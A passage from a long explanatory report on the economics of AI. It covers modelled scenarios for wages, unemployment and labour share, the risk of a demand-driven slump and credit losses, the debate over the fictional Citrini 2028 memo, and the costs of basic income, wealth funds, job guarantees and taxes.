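| Cognitive workers' wages | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
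| Other workers' wages | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI has added the equivalent of ten months' ordinary growth. In the substantial one, the economy is growing faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, but unemployment is still fairly low. In the extreme one, unemployment is higher than it was in the United States after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate peaked at just under 10 per cent. Growth is still below the 20 per cent a year that Nordhaus set as the threshold for a growth singularity.

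### How displaced workers look for jobs

Suppose AI does much of the work of an insurance company's claims handlers. The company might keep them all if their pay fell far enough. In the model, though, pay for cognitive work adjusts slowly, and after a year half the gap remains between actual pay and the level that would keep everyone employed. The company wants fewer people at the wage it is paying, so it stops replacing those who leave and lays off any others it doesn't need.

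The laid-off claims handlers can look for work in either group, but their search is less effective outside their own. In normal times it is 17 per cent as effective, so 100 of them looking for jobs as builders or care assistants fill vacancies only as fast as 17 people experienced in those jobs would. In the extreme scenario, they fill vacancies only as fast as four would. There are also few openings in their old occupations, and employers elsewhere take time to advertise the extra jobs. In the extreme scenario, these employers advertise half of the missing positions each month.

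Korinek and colleagues derived the 17 per cent from American data for 2010–19, when about one in seven unemployed people who found a job changed groups. The lower figures are guesses with some support. Only 10 per cent of managers and professionals who found jobs left cognitive work, compared with 28 per cent of sales and office staff. Changing occupation would probably also be harder if millions of people were trying to do it at once.

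The results imply that in the extreme scenario, about 47 of every 100 people in the labour force have cognitive jobs in 2030, down from 60. About 41 have other jobs, up from 36, and 12 are unemployed, up from 4. In the substantial scenario, cognitive occupations lose only 2.5 of every 100 workers. Of these, 1.8 have moved to non-cognitive jobs by 2030 and 0.7 still need to.

How much of the damage takes the form of unemployment depends on how fast pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different speeds:

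| Pay gap remaining after a year | Cognitive wages | Other wages | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% |
| 50% | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | +25.8% | 21.7% |
| 90% | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% |

When wages adjust slowly, people who keep their jobs have their pay protected, but more people lose their jobs. The evidence on what speed to assume is mixed, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff but do adjust what they offer new hires.

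The first row also shows a weakness of the model. Both groups start on the same wage, so an electrician would end up earning nearly three times as much as an accountant, yet cognitive employment falls by only 1.3 per cent. In the model, nobody leaves a job for a better-paid occupation. In reality, many accountants would retrain, which would narrow the wage gap.

### Why total labour income barely changes

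In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by about a third and labour's share of it falls by a quarter, from about 0.60 to 0.45. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive the whole increase. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, treats this as the central point in judging how much redistribution AI will require. Fewer people have jobs, but the average wage is 9.7 per cent higher.

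The two changes cancel out mostly by coincidence. The result depends heavily on how much investors add to the capital stock when capital earns more. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the rent that capital earns, and also try other values. In the table, total labour income is GDP multiplied by the labour share.

| Extra capital per 1% rise in its rent | GDP | Average wage | Labour share | Total labour income |
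|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% | −17% |
| 3% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% | About the same |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% | +7% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% | +17% |

If capital is hard to expand, firms bid up its price and its owners take most of the gains. Workers then lack equipment and have also lost tasks. If capital is easy to expand, its price hardly moves and more of the gains go to wages.

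The 3 per cent figure is half of a long-run estimate by the economist Ben Moll and two colleagues, but it exceeds what five years of saving at historical rates would provide. Korinek and colleagues justify it by saying that investors worldwide pay for computing capacity and that companies can build it in a year or two. If power stations or chip factories took longer to build, workers would do worse than in the main results.

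The capital assumption also affects whether the winners could compensate the losers. In the main version of the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' total pay is 31 per cent lower than without AI. A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the loss and still leave everybody else more than 20 per cent better off. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case that combines the substantial scenario's modest productivity gains, the extreme scenario's rates of job loss, and scarce capital. In that case, GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 per cent of the gain.

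### Why other workers' pay rises by a third

AI does none of the work outside cognitive occupations, but the rest of the economy needs more of it. Anthropic gives the example of construction, where faster designs and permits would lead to more building projects and so to more demand for builders. This is the weak-link effect, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it gives:

wage growth factor = (output growth factor ÷ employment growth factor)²

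In the extreme scenario, output is 1.32 times as large as without AI, while employment in the other occupations grows to about 1.14 times its starting level. Dividing the first number by the second and squaring the result gives 1.34, close to the reported wage increase. If retraining raised employment in those occupations to 1.25 times its starting level and output stayed the same, wages would rise by only about 12 per cent.

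The large pay rise therefore depends on displaced workers struggling to change occupation and on robots not doing physical work. Korinek and colleagues end their model at 2030 largely because it leaves out robots.

The model may also be wrong that cognitive jobs must shrink. It treats the economy as producing a single product, so it cannot represent an industry that automates, cuts its prices and then hires more people. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, points out that this can happen if demand grows enough. Suppose AI takes over four of the ten hours a tax adviser spends on each client. If lower prices then double the number of clients, advisers' total hours rise by 20%. Some of the model's reviewers raised the same doubt. Korinek and colleagues reran the scenarios with different assumptions about capital and pay but kept the elasticity between tasks the same,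 although they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

### How plausible the extreme scenario is

The model calculates what the economy could produce and assumes that people will buy it, so it leaves out the possibility that falling wages reduce spending and cause more layoffs. It also leaves out the possibility of a financial crisis. If investors lost faith in data centres halfway through, the 56 per cent increase in capital would not happen. The model does not include any government response either, such as retraining for displaced workers or regulation to slow adoption.

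The averages also understate individual losses. In the model, a manager who becomes a warehouse worker immediately earns the same as other warehouse workers, but the paper cites evidence that displaced workers typically lose 10 to 20 per cent of their pay when they find a new job.

Moll, whose work provided the model's treatment of capital, doubts that growth will be nearly this fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports Moll's view that explosive growth would need several unlikely things to happen together, including automated AI research and much faster adoption than with earlier technologies. Moll has also bet $40,000 that American GDP per head will not grow by 15 per cent in any single year up to the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). In the extreme scenario,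 he would lose the bet about four years before the deadline.

Other models allow for growth at least as fast. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* found that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year once AI had automated 30 per cent of tasks, slightly more than in the extreme scenario. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, estimated from AI investment that AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. That range includes the substantial and extreme scenarios but not the modest one.

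Adoption may be the weakest part of the extreme scenario, which requires the share of suitable work done with AI to rise sixfold in three and a half years. Nolan, citing the payments company Ramp, reports that the proportion of businesses paying for AI grew by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1 per cent. Adoption could still be fast, because companies that already pay for AI can use it for far more of their work.

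The scenarios will be hard to tell apart at first. Their formulas imply that at the start of 2028 AI would be involved in about 2 per cent of people's work in the modest scenario, 4 per cent in the substantial one and 7 per cent in the extreme one. Most of the difference in GDP and employment comes after that, so until then data on how much work people do with AI, and how much time it saves them, would be more informative than national statistics.

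### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues. The five questions were about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

Nearly a quarter of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 52 per cent thought it could profitably run a small online business with no employees by 2030. Thirty-nine per cent expected AI to make Nobel-level scientific discoveries by 2030, while 40 per cent said it never would. About 30 per cent expected AI to save no time even on work that suited it, and 49 per cent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

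Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately with each person's answers. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 per cent. These runs covered only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030, partly because the pollsters had asked some of the others about 2027 instead.

The result depends on how the researchers converted survey answers into numbers, since the survey did not ask anyone to predict GDP or unemployment. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight listed tasks by 2030, which the researchers counted as 71 per cent of all cognitive work. But when asked about their own jobs, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do tasks that take up 27 per cent of their hours. Using 27 per cent instead of 71 would cut the estimated productivity gain by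 more than 60 per cent.

### How far this is from an economy without paid jobs

Even in the extreme scenario, 88 out of every 100 people in the labour force have a job in 2030. AI has automated about 27 per cent of the work that people used to do, and half of cognitive work still doesn't involve it. Many people would suffer badly, but most would still live on their wages.

The model could not produce an economy without paid jobs even if AI did all cognitive work, because it always leaves the other occupations to people. Suppose every displaced worker eventually found one of those jobs. With the extreme scenario's gain per task and its assumption about capital, the model's formulas imply that GDP would be about 2.4 times as large as without AI, but wages would be about 16 per cent lower and labour's share of income would be 21 per cent. If the supply of capital were unlimited, wages would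 be more than twice as high as without AI. In both cases, everyone who wanted a job would have one until machines could also do physical work.

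## Whether lost wages could cause a slump

A supermarket that replaces its cashiers saves all their wages but loses few sales, because the cashiers spent most of their pay elsewhere. But if every business replaces its staff, they could all lose sales, because workers are also customers. AI could then reduce aggregate demand, the total spending on an economy's output, while allowing the economy to produce more. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios leave this possibility out.

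Suppose automation moves $100 of income from workers, who spend 90 per cent of what they earn, to owners, who spend 40 per cent. Workers spend $90 less and owners spend $40 more, so consumption falls by $50. To keep total spending the same, one of these things has to make up the difference:

| Source of spending | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Investment | Firms spend another $50 on things like data centres |
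| Trade | Exports rise, or imports fall, by $50 |
| Public spending from borrowed money | The government buys another $50 of goods and services |
| Public spending from taxes on owners | The government buys another $83, because the tax cuts owners' consumption by $33 |
| Lower interest rates | A cut large enough to make households and firms spend another $50 |

AI has also created a lot of investment, which could offset a fall in consumption. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a note from the large American trading firm Citadel Securities, put AI investment at 2 per cent of GDP. If labour's share of income fell by 3 percentage points and people spent as in the example, consumption would fall by less than that, 1.5 per cent of GDP. But investment would have to stay high, and much of the money buys foreign equipment. The economist Menzie Chinn says imports offset much of AI investment's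 measured contribution to American GDP, according to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026).

### If nothing fills the gap

Output would then fall by more than $50, because people who lose sales also cut their spending. Suppose total income starts at $1,000, with $600 going to workers and $400 to owners, while investment and other spending stay at $300. After the shift, each group receives half of all income, so people consume 65 cents of the average dollar instead of 70. Output falls to $857, where consumption of $557 plus the $300 of investment and other spending again equals total income. Workers' income drops from $600 to $429, and owners gain $29 instead of the $100 they expected.

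*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) finds a similar result in a fuller model. In its numerical example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent and could eventually raise output by 10 per cent. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, the paper's equations imply that output instead falls by about 7 per cent. Owners' income stays the same, while workers' income falls by almost 12 per cent.

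If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output rises by 10 per cent. Workers lose income at first but end up about 4.5 per cent better off. In this model, then, the same technology can cause a slump or a boom depending on policy, and Fornaro and Wolf do not predict which will happen.

The central bank could face two difficulties. In the early years, firms want fewer workers at the existing wage, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers seldom cut pay, so prices have to rise instead, and the bank has to tolerate inflation. Later, weak spending by workers could push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, where central banks struggle to set rates, a situation called a liquidity trap. Gerard MacDonell, quoted by Finviz, thinks the United States is far from one and that the Federal Reserve has room to cut rates. Fornaro and Wolf also suggest employment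 subsidies or lower taxes on wages, because these both reduce firms' costs and support workers' spending.

### Why firms might not hold back

Firms could cause a slump even if they saw it coming. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, models this with identical firms that sell to the same customers. Suppose one of ten firms replaces a worker paid $100 with AI that costs $60. The worker recovers 30 per cent of her lost pay from other sources. She would have spent 80 per cent of the remaining $70 on the ten firms' products, so together they lose $56 of sales.

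The firm that replaced her saves $40 but loses only a tenth of those sales, or $5.60, so it gains $34.40. If all ten firms do the same, each saves $40 and loses $56 for every worker it replaces. In general:

- one firm gains if its saving is larger than the lost sales ÷ the number of firms
- the firms gain as a group only if the saving is larger than the lost sales

An agreement to keep the workers would be unstable, because any firm could make $34.40 by breaking it. A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the whole $56 loss, so competition makes the problem worse. In the model, only a tax on automation fully corrects it. Here the tax would be $50.40 per worker replaced, equal to the loss to the other nine firms.

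The trap depends on money leaving the sector. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, and none of the $60 paid for AI returns to the firms. If the people who received that $60 spent half of it with the ten firms, the loss of sales would shrink to $26 and every firm would gain from automation. Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend some of their profits, and find that this spending shrinks the problem but doesn't usually remove it.

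Output does not fall in the basic model either. The machines make as much as the workers did, and prices drop until everything sells. The model therefore explains how automation could reduce profits, but not why factories would stand idle, and it does not include a central bank that could respond. Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign to look for would be profits falling during mass layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, quotes Bank of America analysts who saw profits rising relative to wages in February 2026, but this is weak evidence against the model because there were no mass layoffs.

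### The 2028 scenario and its critics

The best-known account of such a collapse is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028 by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah. Citrini presents it as a scenario, not a prediction. Companies start replacing white-collar workers with AI in early 2026, profits rise, and the savings pay for more AI, which replaces more workers. Many of the displaced workers take jobs such as driving for Uber, which lowers pay in those jobs too. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent and American share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their peak.

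Weak consumer spending does not stop the investment in AI, because companies buy AI to save money. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI supplier sells it four times as much, even though the company's total costs have fallen by $15 million.

Citrini argues that fairly few layoffs could do a lot of damage because high earners spend so much. It estimates that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. But it says that white-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of such spending, so if 2 per cent of them stopped it, the total would fall by only 1.5 per cent. A fall as large as Citrini's estimate would require the layoffs to hit unusually big spenders, or people who still had jobs to cut back out of fear.

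The memo appeared on a Sunday in February 2026, and shares fell the next day. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that IBM dropped nearly 13 per cent and the investment firm KKR 9 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first AI-related dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The reaction shows how nervous investors were, but it is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

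Citadel Securities objected to the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computing but never circulates among consumers. It argued that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, public spending or net exports must rise too. That is correct, but output might not rise. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, output falls even though the economy could produce more than before.

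Citadel also said that a lasting collapse in demand would require, among other things, machines to replace nearly all labour, governments to do nothing and investment to absorb very little of the profits. These conditions seem too strict, since Fornaro and Wolf model a slump caused by a shift of 3 percentage points in income shares. But their slump requires a passive central bank, so Citadel's conditions are more reasonable for a slump that policy could not cure.

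Other economists replied that the memo neglects prices. If AI cuts the price of tax advice from $500 to $100, each client has $400 more to spend on other things. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, complains that Citrini "freezes the economy at step one", when workers have lost income but nobody has yet benefited from cheaper services. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, could not think of a case where technology had caused an economic crisis by disrupting industries. The 1990s technology boom led to a recession only when it ended.

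Tyler Cowen goes further in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He argues that AI would create extraordinary new things to buy, and that falling prices would let people's existing wealth buy more. He also argues that the owners of AI could not earn billions from a flood of goods unless most people could afford to buy many of them. This last argument depends on AI companies selling mainly to the general public, when they could also sell to governments, other firms and the rich.

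By late 2026 the scenario had a mixed record. In the scenario, output per hour is growing by October 2026 at rates not seen since the 1950s, but actual growth was an annualised 1.4 per cent in the second quarter. Pay did lag behind prices, as the scenario predicted. November's unemployment rate of 4 per cent doesn't count against it, because its worst layoffs come in 2027. But Linas calculates that the scenario would require the economy to change at least ten times as fast as it ever has.

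### How job losses could reach lenders

Falling prices do not reduce what people owe. One of Citrini's characters is a product manager whose income drops from $180,000 to $45,000 when she loses her job and starts driving for Uber. If her mortgage payments are $3,000 a month, they rise from 20 to 80 per cent of her income. She might keep paying for several months by using her savings and giving up holidays and restaurants, so other businesses would lose income before her bank did. If many of her neighbours later had to sell their homes at the same time, house prices would fall and the bank might not recover its money.

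Modest losses can make a bank cut lending sharply. Suppose a bank has lent $100, using $92 from depositors and $8 of its own capital. If a tenth of the loans default and it recovers 60 per cent of their value, it loses $4, which is half its capital. To restore the old ratio of capital to loans, it has to raise new capital or shrink its lending to $50. A builder with plenty of customers might then be unable to borrow for a new van. This could happen while output was still growing, because the profits from AI would go to shareholders, and people who had lost their jobs could still default on their mortgages.

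Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes. If borrowers defaulted on 5 per cent of that debt and lenders lost 30 per cent of the defaulted amount, the loss would be $195 billion. Government-backed companies guarantee many of these mortgages, which would protect the banks. But these companies do not buy the largest loans, which usually go to people on high salaries.

Business loans might go bad sooner. Private credit, lending by investment funds instead of banks, grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion in 2026, and a good deal of it went to software companies. Many of these companies charge per user, so a client that cuts 15 per cent of its staff also cancels 15 per cent of its licences. In Citrini's fictional scenario, the customer-service software company Zendesk defaults on its real $5 billion loan.

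Investors in these funds usually can't withdraw their money suddenly, which makes a panic less likely than at a bank. However, some of the money comes from life insurers that invest people's retirement savings. In the story, regulators respond to the defaults by requiring insurers to hold more capital, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets when few people are buying.

*Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper from the group PDI, adds up potential losses across household debt, company debt, shares, pensions and insurance. Its estimates range from $15–18 trillion to $62–72 trillion, and the upper figure is about twice America's annual GDP. The lowest range comes from a scenario with no net job losses, so much of the risk the paper measures does not depend on mass unemployment. Such totals could count some losses twice, because a fall in share prices is also a loss for the pension funds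 that own the shares.

A fall in AI companies' shares would reduce spending even without defaults. EconoTimes reports an estimate that share wealth accounted for about half of the 2 per cent growth in American consumption in 2025. If the AI boom ended in a crash, shareholders would cut their spending at the same time as firms cut investment. Shareholders' spending and firms' investment are the two things most likely to have been making up for lost wages.

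### Whether the owners need customers

Chace thinks that if the owners of the machines let everyone else starve, their assets "would become useless, because they would have no customers left". But the economy could keep growing with very few consumers, because the owners could sell to one another. Someone whose robots grow food could trade with someone whose robots build houses, and both could sell to governments or use their machines to build bigger houses, private spacecraft or more machines.

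Some owners would still be ruined. A chain of discount supermarkets is worth little if its shoppers have no money, and turning its shops and warehouses into something the rich want would take time. General-purpose robots and computers would keep much more of their value because their owners could switch them to other work. The transition could be harsh, with bankruptcies, empty shops and defaults, even if the economy eventually settled down.

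The owners also would not profit by giving people money to spend at their businesses. If an owner pays $100 in tax and the recipients spend all of it at his shop on goods that cost $30 to make, he gets his $100 back but has lost the $30 he spent making the goods. He might still support the tax out of compassion or fear of unrest.

History also suggests that an economy can grow for a long time while workers get little of the gain. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period the "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, and according to Lichtenberg, Allen thinks Britain and the United States have been in another since the early 1970s. Lagging pay did not make demand collapse in either period, but people still had jobs, so neither period shows what would happen without wages.

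### A slump or permanent joblessness

In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noah Smith says that if AI does crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". That is reasonable for a slump, because more spending normally brings back the lost jobs. More spending might not bring back jobs lost in an economic singularity, because lower interest rates can encourage spending but cannot make people employable if machines do everything for less.

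A temporary slump could still cause lasting job losses. Research on past recessions suggests that they speed up automation (Rosalsky 2026, *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?*). If a firm lays off fifty clerks in a recession, AI may be able to do their work by the time orders return, so the firm may not rehire them. Spending and output could then recover fully without a full recovery in employment.

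## How people could live without wages

People who couldn't earn a living from a job would need income from the government, property or other people. The best-known proposal is a universal basic income, in which the government pays everyone the same amount of cash whether or not they work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest, yet $15,000 is slightly below the poverty line for a single person.

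### What a basic income would cost

Chace quotes the economist John Kay's objection that any basic income will be either unacceptably low or unacceptably expensive. If everyone receives it, its cost as a share of GDP is:

payment per person ÷ GDP per person

American GDP is roughly $93,000 per person. The table shows what three different payments would cost as the economy grew, in today's dollars.

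| GDP per person, compared with today | $15,000 each | $40,000 each | 40% of GDP per person each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 16% | 43% | 40% |
| Twice as high | 8% | 22% | 40% |
| Five times as high | 3% | 9% | 40% |
| Ten times as high | 2% | 4% | 40% |

Kay is right about today's economy. In an economy ten times as rich, paying everyone $40,000 would use 4 per cent of GDP, but getting there would take 24 years if GDP per person grew by 10 per cent a year, and 116 years at 2 per cent. Growth doesn't change the last column, so Kay's dilemma remains if people judge a payment by how far it falls behind what others have.

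These figures overstate the burden, because many people would pay the money back in tax. If a flat tax of 16 per cent on all income funded the $15,000 payment, someone with an income of $93,000 would pay about as much as she received, someone with $30,000 would gain about $10,200, and someone with $300,000 would lose $33,000. As wages disappeared, more of the cost would fall on the owners of capital.

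Replacing workers' lost pay would cost much more than preventing poverty. Tabarrok sets out the arithmetic in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). He assumes that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2 per cent a year and workers would receive 60 per cent of it. To keep their total income on that path, the government would have to transfer this share of GDP:

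60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + growth rate with AI))^years − labour's remaining share

After ten years, the formula gives these results:

| Labour share after ten years | 2% growth | 5% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15% | None | None |
| 23% | 37% | 22% | 5% |
| 0% | 60% | 45% | 28% |

The case that most surprised Tabarrok is very close to the 5 per cent in the middle row, where labour's share collapses but fast growth keeps the transfer manageable. The bottom row extends his formula to an economy without wages. Even with 10 per cent growth, the transfer would be larger than the total tax American governments now collect, about a quarter of GDP. A basic income of $15,000 would by then cost only 6 per cent of GDP, but it would replace less than a quarter of the lost pay.

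The calculation assumes values for growth and labour's share, which might not change together. Tabarrok accepts that redistribution would be very difficult if labour's share fell dramatically while growth stayed ordinary.

### Which prices would fall

Chace expects AI to bring the cost of a good standard of living close to zero, though he accepts that land, energy and raw materials would not be free. If machines' work cost nothing, a product's price could fall by the cost of all the human labour that goes into it. This includes work done by suppliers. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation between Imas and Trammell, includes the point that nothing is yet fully automated in this sense, because people still help to make the machines. Some hypothetical prices show how much the effect could vary:

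| | Price today | Human labour, including suppliers' | Price without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | $200 | $170 | $30 |
| Washing machine | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| Month's rent on a city flat | $2,000 | $600 | $1,400 |

Software and advice would become very cheap, and manufactured goods fairly cheap. Rent would fall least, because city tenants pay largely for location. It might even rise, since people who spent less on other things could bid more for the same flats. Materials and energy might get cheaper over time as robots mined more copper and built more solar panels, but robots can't add land to central London or make status goods abundant. Only a few hundred people can sit in the front rows of a city's opera house, however rich the city becomes. Korinek likewise expects machine-made goods to keep getting cheaper while things that need a human touch become the bottleneck.

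People living on a fixed payment could become poorer even if most prices fell. If a woman spends 40 per cent of her basic income on rent, and rents double while all other prices halve, her cost of living rises by 10 per cent. A government could leave her short if it adjusted payments using the average prices paid by richer households, who spend a smaller share of their income on rent. Free public housing or building more homes would protect her better than cash.

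Low costs also lead to low prices only if companies compete. In Jackson and Kanik's model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), a company with a monopoly on AI keeps its price high and slows adoption. The wages of workers whom AI can replace fall less than under competition, but total output is also lower, so there is less to share.

### Comparing the main proposals

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies by whether they give people agency, protect their welfare, are feasible and would hold up in different scenarios. Jacobs and Imas wrote it for the DeepMind Institute, which Google's AI laboratory set up to publish essays on AGI. The institute says its essays are not Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

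A policy can pass some of these tests and fail others. Wage insurance is fairly easy to introduce but useless if there are no jobs. Public ownership could last much longer, but it takes years to build up.

| Proposal | How it works | Who pays | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Everyone gets the same cash | Taxpayers | Rents absorb it, or a later government cuts it |
| Negative income tax | Cash shrinks as other income rises | Taxpayers | Officials can't track incomes quickly |
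| Public wealth fund | The state owns shares and pays out dividends | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | It starts too late or politicians raid it |
| Personal capital accounts | Each person owns shares | Taxpayers or companies, as above | People sell too early or invest badly |
| Job guarantee | The state offers everyone a paid post | Taxpayers | The work is pointless or machines do it better |
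| Wage insurance | The state tops up a lower wage in a new job | Taxpayers or insured workers | There is no new job |
| Retraining | The state pays for new skills | Taxpayers | Machines learn the new job too |

Until 2022, a US federal programme offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year would have received $5,000 a year. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that eligible workers were more likely to find work and did not earn notably less in the long run. Anthropic (2026) notes in its June policy framework that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

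Retraining has had mixed results. The most successful American programmes screened applicants and trained them for industries that were hiring locally, which led to large and lasting gains in pay. Retraining under the trade programme also raised annual earnings, but the gains faded within a decade, possibly because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. Faster AI progress would shorten that period. If a course takes two years and machines can do the job three years after the course starts, a graduate gets one year of work.

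A job guarantee could continue after the economic singularity, since a subsidised job does not have to compete with a machine on price. During the 1930s, two American programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration, each employed about 3 million people out of a labour force of about 50 million. Dynan and colleagues doubt that public construction could absorb so many people today, because it now needs more skill and equipment. They suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead. Employing 30 million people at $30,000 each would cost $900 billion, or just under 3 per cent of GDP. That is much cheaper than a basic income, but a job guarantee gives nothing to people too ill to work.

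A negative income tax gives money to people with low or no earnings. Suppose it guarantees $15,000 and shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns. Someone who earns $10,000 receives another $10,000, and someone who earns $30,000 receives nothing. Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies and recommends a negative income tax as the central part of a phased strategy. A team of AI agents made the assessment, so the ranking depends on how well they judge policy. A negative income tax costs far less than a basic income while most people have wages, but the saving shrinks as wages disappear, because more people qualify for the full amount.

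Cash has also been tested in more trials than any other option. *Right on Time* (2026), a report by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, counts more than 250 American pilots in the past decade. In one of the largest, researchers gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, and the recipients worked one to two hours a week less than people who got $50 a month. A small reduction in work would hardly matter in an economy that needed few workers. But trials can't show what would happen to rents and taxes if everyone received the money, and most recipients could still get a job if the payments stopped.

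Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would also hurt some poor people. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that much more of the money would go to childless adults who are neither old nor disabled. A flat payment that is enough for a healthy man of 30 may be far too little for a severely disabled teenager.

### Owning the machines

In *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?* (2026), the journalist Robert Kuttner retells Leontief's parable of an economy so automated that its only worker flips a switch. Everyone else's living then depends on who owns the machines. If a small group owns them, the rest need a share of the owners' income every year. The alternative is to spread ownership of the machines more widely.

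*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control they give people over capital. A basic income gives them very little, since citizens can only vote for the government that taxes and regulates companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can also vote as a shareholder. With "universal basic capital", each citizen owns shares directly and receives dividends even if the company moves abroad.

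A fund that paid everyone an income would have to be very large. At a return of 4 per cent, paying every American $15,000 a year would take nearly $130 trillion, whereas all listed American companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. Norway comes closest to having such a fund. Its oil fund was worth about $2 trillion, or about $357,000 per Norwegian, and withdrawing 3 per cent a year would provide about $10,700 each. Alaska's fund is much smaller per resident, and paid $1,000 to each eligible resident in 2025. If AI raised investment returns to 10 per cent, the United States would still need about $51 trillion.

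Personal accounts also grow slowly. A deposit of $1,000 at birth that grows by 7 per cent a year is worth about $3,400 at 18. Anthropic recommends giving everyone such an account, funded partly with shares in AI companies, but accepts that the accounts can't compensate people who lose their jobs soon. Because the accounts need time to grow, it wants to start them before disruption is visible.

Acquiring the shares raises further problems. A government that borrows to buy them gains only if their returns exceed its interest payments. One that takes shares only from AI companies has to decide which companies count. A fund limited to the stock market would also miss privately owned firms, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. But a fund that invested in start-ups would sometimes make large, public losses.

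Trammell and Ho point out that people could buy shares with their basic income, but they give several reasons why the state might buy shares for them. People may save too little, large investors can make investments that small ones can't, and wide ownership may protect everyone from the power of a few. This protection matters most if people cannot rely on future governments to keep paying a basic income.

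### Which taxes would still work

Wages are easier to tax than capital because employers report them and most workers can't move abroad at short notice. In one scenario by Dynan and colleagues, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. They assume this income is taxed at 15 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for that group's income in general. After thirty years, federal debt is 49 per cent of GDP lower than it would have been without AI. If the extra income had gone to both capital and labour, the reduction would have been 94 per cent of GDP.

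Raising the tax rate on capital would therefore bring in a lot of money, but it would also discourage investment, and companies could invest in other countries instead. A consumption tax reaches owners when they spend, wherever their income came from, but very rich people spend little of what they earn. A man who makes $1 billion and spends $10 million pays $2 million, or 0.2 per cent of his income, under a 20 per cent consumption tax. The government would collect more only when he or his heirs spent the rest.

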